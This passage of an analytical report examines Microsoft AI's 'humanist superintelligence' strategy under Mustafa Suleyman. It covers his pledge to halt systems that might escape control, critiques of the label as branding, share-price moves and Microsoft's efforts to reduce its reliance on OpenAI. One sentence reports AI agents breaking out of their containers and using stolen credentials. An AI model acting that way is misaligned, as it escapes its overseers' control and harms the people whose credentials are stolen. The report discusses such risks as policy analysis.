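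A promise to stop development is much stronger than a promise to delay release, because a system that can escape control might do so inside the company, before any customer has used it. The pledge also requires Microsoft to prove that the system is safe, whereas a weaker pledge would let work continue until someone found a danger. But it applies only once someone decides that a system might escape control, and Suleyman did not say who would decide or how.

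He did name three capabilities that would raise the risk: setting goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. He saw no sign of self-improvement or autonomous operation at the time and expected them to start emerging within five or perhaps ten years. He proposed caution, audits, more work with governments and public declarations of how close companies were to each capability. He did not propose stopping when one appeared. This is compatible with what he had told Axios about self-improvement, but it makes the pledge narrower than a reader of the headline might think. His forecast also soon looked wrong. Nine months later he was writing about AI agents that had broken out of their containers and used stolen credentials, which is autonomous action by any ordinary standard.

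Husain asked how much people could trust such promises, given that Microsoft had disabled some services used by the Israeli Ministry of Defense only after The Guardian reported on possible mass surveillance. Microsoft had initially said it had no evidence that Israel had broken its terms. Suleyman praised the reporting and said the company had acted as soon as it knew. Still, Microsoft's own checks had missed something that outsiders found. Misuse by a customer is a different problem from a model that escapes control, but a pledge that relies on Microsoft to recognise a dangerous system could fail in the same way.

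Suleyman went further on 30 November 2026. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he told Axios, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), adding that in that case "we should stop entirely". But he was vague about how much risk would justify stopping. In September, Herrera had asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Suleyman dismissed it as "not really a helpful frame". Such estimates are certainly rough, but a company that promises to stop when a system is too dangerous needs some idea of how much risk it will accept.

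### The 2027 target

Between these promises, Suleyman set a target that sounds very much like racing. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," he said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2 April 2026). Microsoft aimed to reach the state of the art by 2027 in models that handle text, images and audio, as part of a push to build alternatives to the most powerful tools from OpenAI and Anthropic.

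Rivals largely determine what counts as state of the art, so a company that sets a date for reaching it ties its own pace to theirs. The target doesn't break the December pledge, which covers only systems that might run away. It is much harder to reconcile with Suleyman's statements to Albergotti that capability should no longer be the most important measure and that people would have to sacrifice some of it. If control does reduce capability, Microsoft can match the best models only if its rivals accept a similar loss or it finds a way to keep control that sacrifices less capability.

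Microsoft's plan was ambitious from the beginning, although Roetzer had predicted that commercial pressure would gradually wear down its caution. In the November 2025 interview with Goldman and Kahn, Suleyman wanted a team culture focused on "developing the absolute frontier". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes him as telling Business Insider that Microsoft had to train "frontier models of all scales". Microsoft meant to keep up with the leaders, whether or not it accepted the word "race", so the critics who said it was joining the race were right in the sense that matters most for safety.

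They have less evidence that Microsoft sacrificed safety to do so. The company has formal procedures that could lead it to hold a model back. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes modelling the risks of certain dangerous capabilities to guide its tests, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company strengthened its reviews before release. Still, as of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly reported case of Microsoft slowing or withholding one of its own models for safety. The closest example in Suleyman's interviews is ordinary product testing. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that a Copilot feature that carries out tasks in a web browser was not yet generally available because it sometimes made mistakes, such as buying the wrong thing.

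The lack of a known case does not show that the pledge was empty. Microsoft might have held back a model without announcing it, or might never have built one dangerous enough for the pledge to apply. In April 2026 it was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind gives up little by promising to stop at a danger its rivals will probably reach first.

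## The break from OpenAI: charges of branding and the view of investors

The Wall Street Journal's headline described Microsoft's vision as "free from OpenAI". Herrera's article described the plan for self-sufficiency before turning to Suleyman's promise to put human interests and guardrails first. The Week included both ideas in its title, *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI*. Readers of this coverage could reasonably wonder whether "humanist" was just a pleasant name for becoming independent of a supplier.

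In *AI*, a newsletter post that quotes the Journal at length, Michael Parekh thought Microsoft was being pragmatic. The Journal passages explain why Microsoft might want other options. Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI was building its own data centres and forming partnerships with Amazon and Oracle, both rivals of Microsoft. OpenAI was also selling more to businesses, which are Microsoft's main customers. Its business product brought in roughly 40% of its revenue, up from 30% at the start of 2025.

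Parekh also compared OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue with its $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centres and power. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, sold it computing and bought its models, so it stood to lose in several ways if OpenAI could not pay its bills. Microsoft's own models would keep Copilot running, but would not protect the value of its stake or Azure's sales to OpenAI.

The headline was premature, however. In November 2025 Microsoft was free to try to replace OpenAI's models, but it was not close to managing without them. Some Microsoft employees had told the Journal that replacing OpenAI's technology could take years. Suleyman said that having OpenAI's models until 2032 gave his team time to develop leading ones of its own.

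### Was "humanist" only a label?

Goldman and Kahn called Microsoft the latest company to "rebrand" its advanced AI work as a drive towards superintelligence. They wrote that the idea was, for now, "better marketing than science", because no such system existed and scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. They were judging AI as it stood in 2025, and by December 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

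Meta had renamed its AI work Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, five months before Microsoft's announcement. Goldman and Kahn also mentioned Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had begun to look beyond AGI, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Anthropic had a team studying how to control a future superintelligence, the problem that Suleyman said nobody had solved. Of these companies, only Meta had clearly renamed existing work.

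The charge of branding still fits Microsoft fairly well, because the company was giving a new name to work that was largely under way. The self-sufficiency effort was about a year old, and most of the team's first members already worked in the division.

Goldman and Kahn saw the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. Suleyman gave a similar explanation in his essay, writing that he used the term "to clearly indicate this isn't about some directionless technological goal". The dispute is therefore over whether Microsoft's work would match the word.

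Preston Gralla took up that dispute in Computerworld's *Is Microsoft's 'Humanist Superintelligence' vision more than an empty slogan?* He complained that technology companies love "marketing-tested slogans" that turn out to be old ideas, and found it "difficult not to be cynical" about Microsoft's. He described AGI as a machine that could take on just about any task and act without human intervention. Suleyman's definition does have some content by comparison, since it calls for systems with narrower work and less autonomy, but Microsoft could still ignore it.

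Okoone's *Microsoft’s HSI vision offers an alternative to AGI*, from December 2025, counters that Microsoft had a real strategy. It points to Suleyman's record, including an ethics unit he set up at DeepMind and his book *The Coming Wave*, which warns about autonomous weapons and engineered biological threats. It also argues that specialised AI is better business, citing McKinsey's finding that around 80% of firms using generative AI saw no significant effect on profits, and MIT research in which 95% of pilot projects were failing. Neither figure compares specialised tools with general ones, so they are poor support for that argument. Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Chief Succeeds Where Copilot Does Not* praises Suleyman as "plain-spoken and honest" and as an antidote to the industry's over-marketing of AI, but accuses Microsoft itself of a heavy-handed push that was alienating customers.

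In *Microsoft Walks Back the AI Hype*, the technology journalist Dana Blankenhorn (2025) called "humanist superintelligence" a buzzword for Little AI, his term for software that does one thing, such as customer service. Big AI, such as ChatGPT, tries to do everything. He preferred Little AI because he thought developers could train it not to lie. Goldman and Kahn thought the name made Microsoft's work sound more advanced than it was, whereas Blankenhorn thought it covered a retreat to something modest and sensible. He expected a market crash and thought that Microsoft, like IBM a generation earlier, wanted to survive it, but he doubted that Microsoft would.

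Blankenhorn read the essay accurately but was wrong about where Microsoft was heading. In August 2026 Ali Farhadi, who by then led the Superintelligence team, talked to Foley about building Microsoft's own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. A hospital or a bank might well get a specialised product, but it would be built on a general model, as MAI-DxO was.

The timing is the best evidence that the motive was commercial. Microsoft announced the team nine days after its new contract with OpenAI, which made the project possible. But Suleyman could not have started earlier, so he would have chosen the same moment if he were sincere. The dates suggest that independence from OpenAI prompted the announcement, but they are weak evidence of whether he meant what he said about control.

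Suleyman's history counts against the idea that he invented the concern for the occasion. Herrera and Albergotti both noted that his warnings about AI were not new, and he would probably have described any large project of his in these terms, whoever his employer's suppliers were. But his history doesn't show whether Microsoft would build anything different from its rivals. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) later set out a draft code, released for comment, that attached some detailed rules to the word "humanist". The company was not yet using those rules in training, so for its models the word was still mostly a statement of intent.

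### Investors and the fall in the share price

CNBC connected Suleyman's statement that Microsoft was "not building a superintelligence at any cost" with investors' worries about overspending on AI. He was writing about safety, though the connection is understandable because technology companies were spending enormous sums. In the essay, the phrase continues "with no limits", and the limits it then describes are on a system's domain and autonomy. In the shorter article that Business and Finance reprinted, he contrasts superintelligence at any cost with a contained path that follows human values. He had also told Reuters that Microsoft would invest heavily in the team, which would be odd if he were promising to restrain spending.

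TipRanks' *Microsoft Stock (NASDAQ:MSFT) Slips as Post-OpenAI Future Plans Emerge* reported that Microsoft's shares fell over 2% on the afternoon of 6 November, and explained that the news "did not sit well with shareholders, oddly". Kumaresan (2025), in *Microsoft Unveils New Humanist ‘Superintelligence’ Team*, reported that the mood of small investors on the social network Stocktwits slipped from "extremely bullish" to "bullish". They also posted fewer messages about the company, whereas alarming news would normally make people post more.

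The dates make TipRanks' explanation unlikely. According to ConvexTrade's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2025*, the shares reached their high for the year, $542.07, on 28 October. They then fell for eight straight sessions, through Friday 7 November. The first six of those, from 29 October to 5 November, came before Suleyman's announcement.

Microsoft's shares fell 8.3% over the first seven sessions of the losing streak, according to Dow Jones' *Microsoft's Stock Is Suffering Its Longest Losing Streak In Years. What Gives?* (2025). After the eighth session, the loss was 8.6%, or almost $350 billion, according to UNN's *Microsoft records longest stock decline since 2011*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. If the shares fell by about 2% on 6 November, they had already lost roughly 6.4% by the previous evening, so about three-quarters of the decline came before the news.

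Investors also had little new to react to on 6 November. They had known since 28 October that Microsoft could pursue AGI without OpenAI, and the shares peaked that day. A 2% fall in Microsoft's shares was worth about $75 billion, which would be a very large reaction to a team made up mostly of existing staff, with no announced budget or product.

Reports at the time blamed the fall in Microsoft's shares on AI spending. In the quarterly results Microsoft had published on 29 October, its cloud business had grown by 40%, against the 38% analysts expected, but the company had spent $34.9 billion on capital projects and warned that this spending would rise. Other companies' shares also fell. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about 4% in the week Microsoft announced the team, while Apple, which was investing less in AI, gained 0.9%.

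Named analysts seem to have published very little about the team itself. Dow Jones quoted two, who were both discussing Microsoft's results and spending. Jordan Klein of Mizuho wrote that "even good earnings get dismissed", and thought investors were moving money into AI companies whose shares were rising faster. Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI thought the higher spending was holding the shares back, but was optimistic about it because Microsoft was investing in line with demand. TipRanks reported a consensus rating of "Strong Buy", based on 33 recommendations over the previous three months. Most of those must have predated the team, and all concerned the whole company.

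Investors reacted more sharply the following January, again to spending. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) covers a 10% fall on 29 January, after Microsoft reported record spending on AI and slower growth in its main cloud unit. The shares lost slightly more value that day than in the eight-session decline in the autumn.

### How independent Microsoft became

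The March 2026 reorganisation moved Copilot, Microsoft's best-known AI product, from Suleyman to Jacob Andreou. This made independence from OpenAI a larger part of Suleyman's job. It may also help Microsoft's models, since he no longer had to run a consumer product while building them. But Andreou, who wasn't responsible for building the models, was presumably freer to choose OpenAI's for Copilot whenever they were better.

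The two companies loosened their contract again in April, the same month Suleyman set his target of matching the best models by 2027. The changes gave Microsoft more reason to have its own models, because rivals could now offer the same OpenAI technology and Microsoft's income from OpenAI's growth was capped. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, likened the new terms to a rewritten prenup and wrote that they freed Microsoft to compete directly. But Microsoft had already had most of that freedom since October 2025, and the April changes did more to free OpenAI from Microsoft.

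Microsoft presented its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, at its Build developer conference in June. *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that people preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests, and that it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. By then Microsoft relied on Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, so self-sufficiency had to mean more than leaving OpenAI, which it could do by paying another company.

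In July Microsoft began replacing its partners' models with its own in existing products. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was routing some features to MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the products also included the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The change covered only some features of some apps, but it is better evidence of independence than a test score because Microsoft was trusting its own models with paying customers' work.

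Sunil and Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, both wrote that Microsoft was switching models to reduce costs. That supports the commercial reading of the project, although a company can save money with a model and also make it easy to control. On a call with investors at the end of July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, described using a wider range of models as "a margin improvement opportunity". Each time Copilot answers a question with a Microsoft model, the company keeps money it would otherwise pay a partner.

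Microsoft announced a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for any given piece of text. According to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which 80 billion, or about 3%, are active at a time. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days in August and September.

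Microsoft said MAI-Base-2 was four to 12 times more efficient in pre-training than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best base model with downloadable weights. Efficiency here refers to the computation needed to reach a given quality. Suleyman used the top of that range when he told staff that Microsoft had needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation.

At the same staff meeting he said that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. Business Insider made his remarks public, and *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed its report. Microsoft had compared the models on how well they predict patterns in information. That is a sensible way to judge a base model, the raw product of pre-training, but customers use the finished model, after post-training. MAI-Base-2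 was still in post-training and had no release date. Ehsan warned that a lead in pre-training can fade at that stage, and that OpenAI might release something better in the meantime. OpenAI released a newer model in November.

Shareholders took the news calmly. Microsoft's shares rose 1.08% on the day of the announcement, then fell 0.47% in after-hours trading. Ehsan thought shareholders cared more about training efficiency than about beating OpenAI, because Microsoft had spent almost $116 billion on capital projects in the 2026 financial year and cheaper training would get more out of that money. But he did not expect one model to change earnings soon. Microsoft's AI business was already bringing in more than $37 billion a year.

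Investors also have a reason not to want Microsoft to beat OpenAI too decisively, because Microsoft's stake in the company would lose value if customers decided that OpenAI's models were second-rate. 凤凰网 noted that any criticism from Suleyman could affect that investment. Microsoft may profit most if its own models are good enough to bargain with while OpenAI continues to prosper and buy services from Azure.

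In August, Farhadi described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission, and that still seems about right. Microsoft now has a capable reasoning model, a large base model on the way, and its own AI in parts of Office. But in October 2026, Copilot still used OpenAI's models and Azure still sold them. Even Suleyman's comparison with GPT-5.6 depended on the partnership, because Microsoft used confidential technical information about OpenAI's models to make it.
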